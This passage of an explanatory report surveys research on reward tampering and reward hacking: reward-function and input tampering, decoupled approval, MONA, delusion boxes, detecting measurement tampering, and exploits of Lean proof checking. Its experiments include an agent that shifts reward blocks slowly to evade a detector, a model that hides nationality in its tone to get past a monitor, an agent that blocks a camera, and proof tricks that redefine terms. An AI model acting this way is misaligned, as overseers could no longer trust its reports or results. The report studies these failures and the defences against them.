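This good result depends partly on the layout of the grid. If the user had stood in a far corner, the same agent would have had no reason to go there and would have delivered the rocks. If a parameter square had been on the shortest route, the agent would have stepped on it just as readily. The 2016 paper treats this indifference as a risk, whereas Everitt and colleagues treat it as an advantage when the user needs to make changes. They recommend choosing between the two versions based on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user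 change it.

### What the result assumes

The claim about the anticipating agent depends on three assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Its parameters must not carry information about how the world will respond to the agent. The reward must depend on the state of the world, not on the parameters' current values.

Privacy fails if others can see the parameters. Suppose a second agent guards a gate and opens it only to agents whose parameters favour diamonds. An agent that wants rocks could gain by changing its parameters to get through the gate. Everitt and colleagues describe the general case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

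The assumption about information fails if the user's reaction to a changed parameter would reveal something useful. An anticipating agent might then change the parameter just to see what the user does. The ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if its later self would never look at the new parameters.

### Which algorithms ignore interference

Designers may get one of these behaviours without choosing it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines what ordinary learning algorithms do when the agent's chosen action is sometimes replaced, as when a supervisor takes over or a motor breaks. Which behaviour an algorithm produces depends on how it estimates the value of an action.

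Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next, whether or not the agent will get to take it. It therefore learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered, which gives the agent no incentive to disable an off switch. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the action actually taken next. If a supervisor's override lowers the reward, Sarsa assigns a lower value to situations with overrides, and the agent may learn to avoid them.

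Methods that keep whichever policy collected the most reward, such as evolution strategies, may favour a policy that hides from its supervisor, or one that only looks safe to a program that inspects it.

Ignoring interference also has a drawback. A robot trained with Q-learning would not learn to avoid damaging its own arm, because the algorithm values each situation as if the arm will keep responding to commands. It can't distinguish an override the designers want from damage they don't want.

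### Learning a goal the agent can't influence

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that expect their goal to change and don't resist it. These designs treat the user's corrections as the output of a learning process in which the agent's actions can't change what it should expect to learn. Researchers call such a process uninfluenceable.

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it doesn't know, and treats what the user does as evidence about that reward. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want the starting parameters or the intended ones. Every delivery in the table above then has an expected reward of 0. If the agent asks a reliable user first, it can get 2 when the user wants rocks and 1 when the user wants the diamond, for an average of 1.5, so it goes to the user as soon as possible. It would gain nothing by flipping a parameter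 square, because the square doesn't affect what the user wants.

This works only if the agent interprets the evidence correctly. It never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how reliable the user is, and the designers have to specify that in advance. Suppose they set the agent's initial confidence that the user wants rocks to 95 percent, and tell it that a correction is right only 60 percent of the time. After the user asks for the diamond, its confidence in rocks is

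(0.95 × 0.4) ÷ (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 0.93,

and it delivers the rocks anyway. The agent has not tampered with anything, but the user's correction has failed.

The remaining design, the counterfactual reward function, doesn't require the designers to specify the user's reliability. Instead, they pick a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed that policy, and then maximises the predicted function, which its actual actions can't influence. In the grid world, it predicts that the user would have asked for diamonds, so it delivers the diamond.

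One weakness is that the agent may disregard corrections that users make only because of what it did. Suppose the agent blocks a doorway with a rock and the user responds by penalising blocked doorways. The user would not have made this change under the harmless policy, because no doorway would have been blocked. The agent also has to know enough about cause and effect to predict what the user would do in a situation that never occurred.

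| Design | What the agent does | What it delivers | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 | Everything | −1 |
| Current reward function, anticipating changes | Avoids the user and the parameter squares | The rocks | −2 |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Crosses the user's square on its way | The diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user first | The diamond | 1 |
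| Counterfactual reward function | Predicts the user's correction | The diamond | 1 |

The anticipating agent does worse than the tampering agent because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, while the tampering agent delivers the diamond along with the rocks. The value of protecting a reward function depends on how good the function is, and none of these designs helps people write a better one.

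Both learning designs also leave the agent with a motive to gather information, which it might do in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user by force. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. An agent could learn its goal from the user but ignore the possibility that people will change the learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could then replace the process without the agent trying to stop them.

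Their analysis covers tampering with the reward function. An agent that leaves the function alone but feeds it false observations needs a different remedy.

### Screening experience with the current goal

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* presents a training method in which the agent evaluates changes by its current goal, an idea that had been only theoretical for years. The agent learns from records of single steps, each listing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a record's reward differs from what the agent's model of the reward predicts, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new record and one without. It scores the behaviour of both copies with the agent's current estimate of reward. The agent keeps the record only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

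One test world is a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the reward for each rock from −1 to +10. A copy that learns from the high reward starts pushing rocks. Each rock is still worth −1 under the current estimate, so that copy scores badly and the agent discards the record.

In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the screened agents avoided the planted hacks and did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In one grid world, where the agent could corrupt its own view of its surroundings, this worked only because the researchers gave the scorer an accurate model of the world.

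The method depends on the agent having already learned roughly the right goal. In the experiments, it learned this from clean data, which came either from a version of the task without the hack or from random behaviour that was unlikely to find it. In the grid world where the amount of clean training was varied, 300 steps were enough in every run, but with none the agent hacked as much as an unscreened one. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model after the clean training worked as well as the screening. The screening matters when the frozen model contains errors.

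It also has the same drawback as the anticipating agent. If the initial estimate is wrong, a genuine correction from the user can look like a hack, because both would lead to behaviour that the current estimate rates poorly. According to the paper, a badly calibrated starting estimate "can entrench bad preferences". The method also would not help with a boat that had already learned to value the targets in CoastRunners. On the robot tasks, it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

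### Rewards stored in movable blocks

The grid world shows what an ideal planner would do, but neural networks trained by trial and error may behave differently. Researchers can use REALab to measure how much such networks tamper with their feedback. Kumar and colleagues stored the feedback there as the distance between two movable blocks. Moving one block makes the next reading wrong, while moving the other makes all subsequent readings wrong.

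Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used this platform to compare training methods in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor to open a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
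|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a reward channel it can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with the reward stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. The agent in the top row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably just bumped into them, so its 6 percent is a useful baseline.

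The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent it had not seen before. The agent trained against the detector learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. This supports METR's warning about using a monitor as a training penalty, and here the researchers could measure how much the monitor missed.

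### Why decoupling helps

The agents in the last four rows learn from approval. A supervisor rates how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent picks the action with the best rating without planning further ahead. This alone removes most of the tampering. An approval agent has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, but it still grabs them if it passes them while collecting apples.

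Decoupling deals with those remaining opportunities. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and the rating affects only the rated action.

Suppose the supervisor rates honest work at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. An ordinary approval agent gets 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. In the decoupled version, let p be the probability that the agent tampers at a given step. The average ratings are then

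honest work: 1 + 10p

tampering: 0 + 10p.

Tampering inflates both ratings equally, so the rating for work stays 1 higher for any value of p. Uesato and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the average training update is the same as it would be without corruption.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise only the ratings for questions about themselves. If honest work averages 1 and tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, then tampering averages 10p, where p is the fraction of the time the agent tampers. Training therefore favours tampering once p exceeds 10 percent. Below that level the agent still learns to stop, and they suspect that a weaker guarantee could cover cases where such actions are rare.

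The experiments also gave the agents an unusually good supervisor. Their ratings came from a network that had already learned the same task with a secure reward channel. A person would have to rate actions the agent never carried out, without seeing what would have followed, and agents needed about 100 million steps of training. The results average only two training runs, but the difference between 78 and 6 percent is much larger than the variation between runs.

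### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied short-sighted training to language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the largest value of

reward for this step + expected reward for all later steps.

MONA replaces the second term with a forecast by an overseer:

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

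Under MONA, the agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Training doesn't reward an early step that would help only by setting up a later cheat. In a causal influence diagram of MONA, no arrow leads from later rewards to the objective for the current action.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge rated whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so trivial code could pass them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, which the researchers confirmed with separate tests.

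In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model hid nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the difference to decide. The monitor almost never penalised this. The MONA version scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

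The third test was a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with another box and score twice. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, which subtract only half a point in total, so blocking the camera raises the agent's score whenever it has time to do so. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

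### When approval depends on results

MONA protects against cheating only if the overseer judges a step before seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues also tried having a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and using the result as the approval. The model learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. The overseer therefore can't use the most accurate information about whether a step worked.

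MONA's reliance on an overseer's ratings limits what an agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who rated moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers, and the agent still has a motive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

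Good approval is also hard to obtain. Heath (2026) returned to the camera world in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original project's released data, an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a classifier trained on examples. The best agent using this classifier never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

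Heath cautions that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. With more training, the agent might learn the task, or it might learn to block the camera. The result doesn't show whether imperfect approval can be both safe and useful.

### How far this reaches current language models

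Published tests of decoupled approval used game-like worlds, and those of the screening method used both game-like worlds and simulated robots. MONA's tests included a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, but it is now several generations old, and each task had only two steps, far fewer than in the runs that led to the incidents of 2026.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They thought developers could probably still detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and recommended more monitoring first. The July 2026 break-in weakens the case for relying on detection, because OpenAI traced the faulty training tasks only afterwards.

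MONA might have made a difference in the task with the impossible time stamp, because the agent's search for a way into the underlying system would have earned approval only if the overseer considered it a reasonable way to publish a post. But a person or another model would have had to judge every step of every training run, and nobody has published a test of MONA at that scale.

Even a successful test would cover only the incentives that training creates. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may pursue reward hacks for other reasons, for example because its developers gave it a character that leads it to do so. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied their teammates' cheats without any further training.

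## Goals stated over the world itself

An agent that can't edit its reward function may still be able to falsify the information the function receives, which Everitt and colleagues call input tampering. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The reward function still works as programmed, because it rewards the car when its reported position matches the destination.

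Designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of the world instead of the agent's observations. The agent knows the world only through those observations, so such a goal has to refer to what the agent has inferred from them.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a device that sits between an agent and everything it observes. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to this "delusion box". The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back:

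what the agent observes = d(what the world sends),

where d is the agent's program. At the start, d passes everything on unchanged.

Ring and Orseau ask what four ideal agents would do once they had learned that the box exists.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward, which arrives with its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum |
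| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, as early as possible | Shows itself observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use |

The reinforcement learning agent's choice depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r be the average reward for honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because it gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore switches to the box no later than when

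P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent may wait until it is 91 percent sure, but it can become as confident as it needs to be by exploring.

This agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their observations and can no longer see the world. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for observations it wrote itself, because it learns nothing from them about the world outside the box. It behaves as designed, but most people build agents to do something other than learn.

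Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to keep its code intact, because it can give itself full reward for as long as it exists. They add that a Gödel machine would use the delusion box too. They present most of their results as "statements" with supporting arguments instead of theorems.

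### Utility over a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions*, by Bill Hibbard, proposes a remedy based on how people seem to avoid the same problem. Hibbard cares whether his dogs are happy, and when he cannot see them, he judges this from what he knows about them. A film of happy dogs would not change his judgment, because he would know it was a film.

The agent in this design first learns a model of its environment, including how its own actions affect what it sees. It then calculates utility from the model:

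utility = sum over possible states of (probability of the state, given everything seen and done so far) × (value of the state).

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next setting. It can also overwrite its view of the switch.

| What the agent does | Goal defined by the view | Goal defined by the modelled switch |
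|---|---|---|
| Watches the switch | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Always overwrites its view | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that watches is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its expected accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The agent can instead overwrite the view to match its guess every time, which achieves a goal about the view but leaves the agent guessing at random if the goal is about the switch.

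The agent could still overwrite its view during steps when it knows the switch can't change, but it would neither gain nor lose anything by doing so. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe at all. The design thus removes the reward for self-deception but doesn't always give the agent a reason to keep its sensors working.

The design also requires the agent to know which of its actions falsify its observations. An agent whose model left out the overwriting would mistake the false view for the real switch. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a later note, accepts that the design needs an accurate model but argues that a bad model causes simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

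The designers must write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so they can't point to a variable in it. Instead, they supply a description that might include text and pictures, and the agent looks for something in the model that fits. Hibbard's example is a goal that John Smith should be healthy, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps looking.

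### When the motive disappears

Hibbard gave two examples but no general proof. Everitt and colleagues work out the conditions using a variant of their rocks-and-diamonds world in which the agent sees only four nearby squares. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. By stepping on a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to fill all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

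When the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason not to fake its images, because doing so also hides things the agent may need to see. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover it without losing any information. Separating the sensors as a precaution can therefore strengthen the agent's motive to tamper.

One solution is to define the reward function over the agent's entire history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of choices reliably completes the task, the function can reward only that sequence. In the example, it would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. This shows that a suitable reward function exists, but anyone who could write it could more easily program the moves directly.

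Hibbard's approach is more practical. The reward function reads the agent's beliefs about the world, which the agent has formed from its history. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent has no motive to tamper with its own predictive model under this scheme if

- the reward function stays fixed,
- the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and
- the agent plans as if it will always use its current predictive model.

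An agent that does anticipate changes to its model may want to prevent them. Suppose its beliefs are a pair of numbers, the probability that the diamond is in place and the probability that it is missing. Further training might produce an equally good model that lists them in the opposite order. A belief of (0.9, 0.1) would then become (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the first number would reward the opposite behaviour. The agent could avoid this by refusing to learn, or by making sure someone updates the reward function to match.

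Even without a motive to change the model, the agent may fool a reward function that misreads its beliefs. The beliefs must also contain the relevant fact, which they will only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal it. Otherwise, an agent that predicts its future observations has no reason to keep track of that fact. In the example, adding a fifth fake clears the lens, so the agent has a reason to keep track of where the real diamond is.

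### When the model's vocabulary changes

As an agent learns, it may replace its model of the world with one that doesn't include the thing its goal is about. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the motion of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it is no longer obvious which states of the new model satisfy the goal.

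An agent that values only its observations avoids the ontological crisis, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. But such an agent also uses the delusion box, so de Blanc tries to translate the goal into the new model instead.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

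De Blanc looks for two tables of probabilities. One, φ, maps new squares to old ones, and the other maps old squares to new ones. With a good pair of tables, each model should be usable to predict what happens in the other. For instance, suppose moving right from new square 4 leads to new square 5. The old model should give the same result: new square 4 maps to old square 3, moving right leads to old square 4, and old square 4 maps back to new square 5. A program adjusts both tables to make such predictions, and the predicted sensor readings, as accurate as possible.

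The utility of a new square is then the average utility of the old squares it corresponds to:

new utility = sum over old squares of φ(old square, given the new square) × old utility.

The table shows his best result from ten runs of the program. The last column adds a different goal, which is to stand on the third of the four old squares.

| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
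|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation sends the agent to the right end, as most people would expect. The added goal is harder to judge. New square 4 is correct if the designers valued old square 3 because it was one step from the right end, but new square 3 is correct if they valued it because it was two steps from the left end. Both descriptions fit old square 3, so the old utility function doesn't show which one the designers had in mind.

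The match between the models is also imperfect. Moving right from new square 2 leads to new square 3, but the route through the old model predicts square 3 only about 28 percent of the time and usually predicts square 4. The program found several solutions from different random starts, so an agent could settle on a worse translation.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and the calculation becomes unmanageable for large models. Because it compares only how states behave, it can't distinguish states that behave identically, even if people care which one the agent is in.

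### Physical law as the invariant

Another way to avoid a crisis is to state goals in terms that will never need translating. The laws of physics seem suited to this because no agent can edit them, but they help only if the goal refers to a physical quantity, such as elapsed time, and the agent tracks that quantity instead of an instrument's reading. The agent in the earlier example changed the clock without breaking any physical law.

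Human knowledge of the laws of physics is also incomplete, so Hibbard concludes that nobody can prove a constraint on how a physically real agent will behave. *Does the Universe Have Bugs* (2026) proposes "adversarial physics", a research programme that would start from something believed impossible and search for arrangements of matter that achieve it. The search would cover unrecognised mechanisms within the known laws as well as phenomena outside them, and according to the paper, AI should make it more feasible. The evolutionary search that turned a circuit into a radio did something similar by accident. An agent cannot edit the laws of physics, but it can still exploit them in ways its designers never considered.

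Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI programmed to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds that there are no souls, so its goal refers to nothing. Tegmark argues that the same could happen to any goal based on current human understanding, such as making life more meaningful.

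He suggests that, to a physicist, a fully defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, leaving quantum effects aside. But physics may not have a well-defined end of time. A function that scored every possible arrangement would also have to cover vast numbers of universes without stars, planets or people, which nobody has any basis for judging.

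Some physical quantities have precise definitions, but maximising them looks undesirable. Maximum entropy, at least without gravity, means a uniform universe in which nothing happens. An AI could maximise the universe's computing capacity without keeping any people. Maximising consciousness, if it has a physical definition, would favour ten billion people in agony over nine billion happy ones. Tegmark concludes that only purely physical goals are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI grows more intelligent, and that no known goal of this kind is desirable. Humans are not the best solution to any physics problem, so an AI with such a goal could probably achieve it better without them.

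Tegmark limits the argument to open-ended goals. Winning a chess game or driving legally to a destination is a well-defined goal because the context and the time available are known. The goals in most of the cases so far, such as making a program faster, were of this kind.

### Concepts that carry over

Later work suggests that a concept can survive a change of model without being fundamental. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. They prove when one agent can be certain that its variable is recoverable from the other's, whatever that other variable is. The variable has to meet two conditions:

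- once its value is known, the two parts tell you nothing more about each other, and
- either part alone is enough to work out its value.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable region of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one region gives almost no information about a distant one. Any other model that fully explains what the two regions have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if it doesn't include atoms. The second condition is needed because the other agent might use one of the two parts as its hidden variable.

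The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more, and the majority result is usually the same in both batches. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result, compared with 1 bit if heads and tails were equally likely to be the majority.

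The theorem largely answers de Blanc's worry about temperature. It doesn't cover his corridor, because the two models there make different predictions. The right end is three moves from the left end in one model and four in the other. The theorem also doesn't cover Tegmark's souls, because nobody can infer anything about them from the observable world. It remains unclear whether health or a meaningful life is more like temperature or more like a soul. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the concept is somewhere in the new model, and the agent still has to find it.

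*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) approaches safety by proposing measurable conditions, including limits on the irreversible flow of information, that any intelligent system would have to meet to remain stable, whatever its objective. But a system could meet these conditions and still pursue something terrible, so they would not supply the desirable goal that Tegmark found missing.

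### Asking a model whether its sensors were altered

Designers who can't define a goal in physical terms might still be able to use information that a trained model has learned. If a model can predict that a camera will show a diamond after a thief has covered the lens, it probably represents the theft somewhere. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets to test whether researchers could extract such information.

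In the simplest set, each example is a short program about a vault that holds a diamond. A protector and a robber act on the vault, and three measurements then check for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. When all three are positive, the example is a real success if the diamond is still there and a fake success if it is gone, for example because a rock of equal hardness has replaced it and someone has altered the other two checks.

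The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements and then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. They could trust the measurements for 5,000 simple programs. Another 20,000 included fake successes, and the detector never learned which they were. "The diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" agree on every trusted example, so a detector can learn either one.

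Some of the methods looked for signs of tampering. One trained a detector on cases where the measurements disagreed, since at least one of them must have been tampered with. Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it rated a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but the paper's text and summary table differ on how close those methods came to a detector trained on the true answers. On stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors, the best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect. The set closest to a real problem contained programs that passed all their tests but were sometimes wrong, and on this set the simple baselines did better than the methods designed to find tampering.

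These are early results on small models, and people or GPT-4 wrote the tampering into the examples. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the work, argues that a reliable detector would let developers train models not to tamper. A reader of the LessWrong copy objected that most important tasks don't allow several robust, independent measurements. Without them, a method that relies on disagreement between measurements would have nothing to learn from.

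Results since 2025 are similarly mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag unusual internal activity in models. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the technique may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but not yet where the stakes are high.

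A model may also notice interference without reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed words in the answers of 19 language models while they were writing. Every model then assigned lower probabilities to the text that followed, which shows that the change had registered. Yet the models almost never reported the interference. Some repaired the answer without comment, and those that mentioned the oddity attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing. The experiment altered the models' output, not their sensors, so it is only indirect evidence about input tampering.

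Surprise, measured as prediction error, detects falsified images best when the changes are crude. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tested a neural-network simulator that compares each new camera frame with its prediction. One false frame in a normal sequence raised the error at least 23-fold and was detected in all 498 clips. When every frame was false but the sequence was consistent, the error rose only 2.8- to 5.6-fold, and a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate caught between 42 and 59 percent of the clips. Changing the image that showed the system its goal caused no surprise, because the simulator never predicts that image. An outside attacker made these changes, but a utility function computed from the model's beliefs would be equally vulnerable to consistent false input from any source.

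Developers could instead train a model to answer questions about what really happened. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse this approach for facts that people can't observe. The model may learn to report what it believes or to give the answers that people would judge to be true. Both strategies get the same reward when the graders are right, but when sensor readings mislead the graders, the honest answer gets less reward.

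*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use this dependence on the grader. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight is, across a range from weak to strong. In deployment, they would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The model would then have to extrapolate from fallible evaluators to one that never makes mistakes, and altered sensors could fool even the best evaluator used in training.

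## Checks placed beyond the agent's reach

Designers who can't rely on an agent to report what happened can still make it hard for the agent to influence the check that decides whether it succeeded. Mathematicians use proof checkers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Developers of coding tests hide the tests from the agent or deny it permission to change them.

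### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, all of which a new proof can use.

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof. The author usually writes the proof as a series of short commands. Software called the front end expands these into a complete argument in Lean's logic, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks each step. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean users accept a proof only once the kernel has checked it. Mistakes in the front end are therefore harmless as long as the kernel checks its output.

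The kernel also relies on axioms, which it accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same.

In Lean, authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. In *The Math Is Haunted*, Abramov (2025) calls it a universal proof because it closes any goal, true or false. Lean normally issues a warning and lists "sorry" as an extra axiom, but the file still compiles.

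### Why "the file compiles" is a weak goal

Suppose an agent has to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it succeeds if its file compiles. The agent could define "prime" to include every positive whole number. Then 100 = 1 + 99 is a sum of two "primes", and the proof takes a line or two. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the theorem is true under that definition. The agent could also add the conjecture as an axiom and cite it. The agents in Google DeepMind's experiment used the first kind of trick, changing what the symbols in a statement meant.

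To prevent this, judges write the statement in a separate file that uses only trusted definitions. A program called comparator then checks that the agent has proved exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms. The judges also export the proof as plain data and run other checkers on it, so that nothing in the agent's files can interfere.

The statement still has to say what people think it says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct:

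for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, though no valid proof can exist.

An expert spots this mistake at once, but longer statements are harder to check. An AI system built by the company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The author argues that Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right, because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

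Sometimes the statement is correct but not the one readers expect. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with a Lean theorem. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

### A prover whose proofs never reached the kernel

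In April 2025 DeepSeek released two models trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, with a reward of 1 for a proof that passed verification and 0 otherwise. The larger model solved 49 of the 658 university competition problems in PutnamBench. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the smaller model, about a hundredth of the size, solved 13 problems that the larger had missed. They presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and printed two of the proofs.

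Lean users found within a day that both printed proofs were incomplete (Zulip Chat Archive, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, 2025). A bug in the front end had suppressed the usual warning about an unproved step, and DeepSeek's software had treated the absence of a warning as success. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counts at least three affected proofs and explains that the kernel was not at fault because it never received them. Checking which axioms the theorem used would have exposed the problem, since Lean had no record of the theorem.

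The maintainer of PutnamBench rechecked all 49 of the larger model's proofs with stricter software, and all passed. But two of the problems had errors in their formal statements that made them much easier than intended, which reduced the headline result from 49 to 47.

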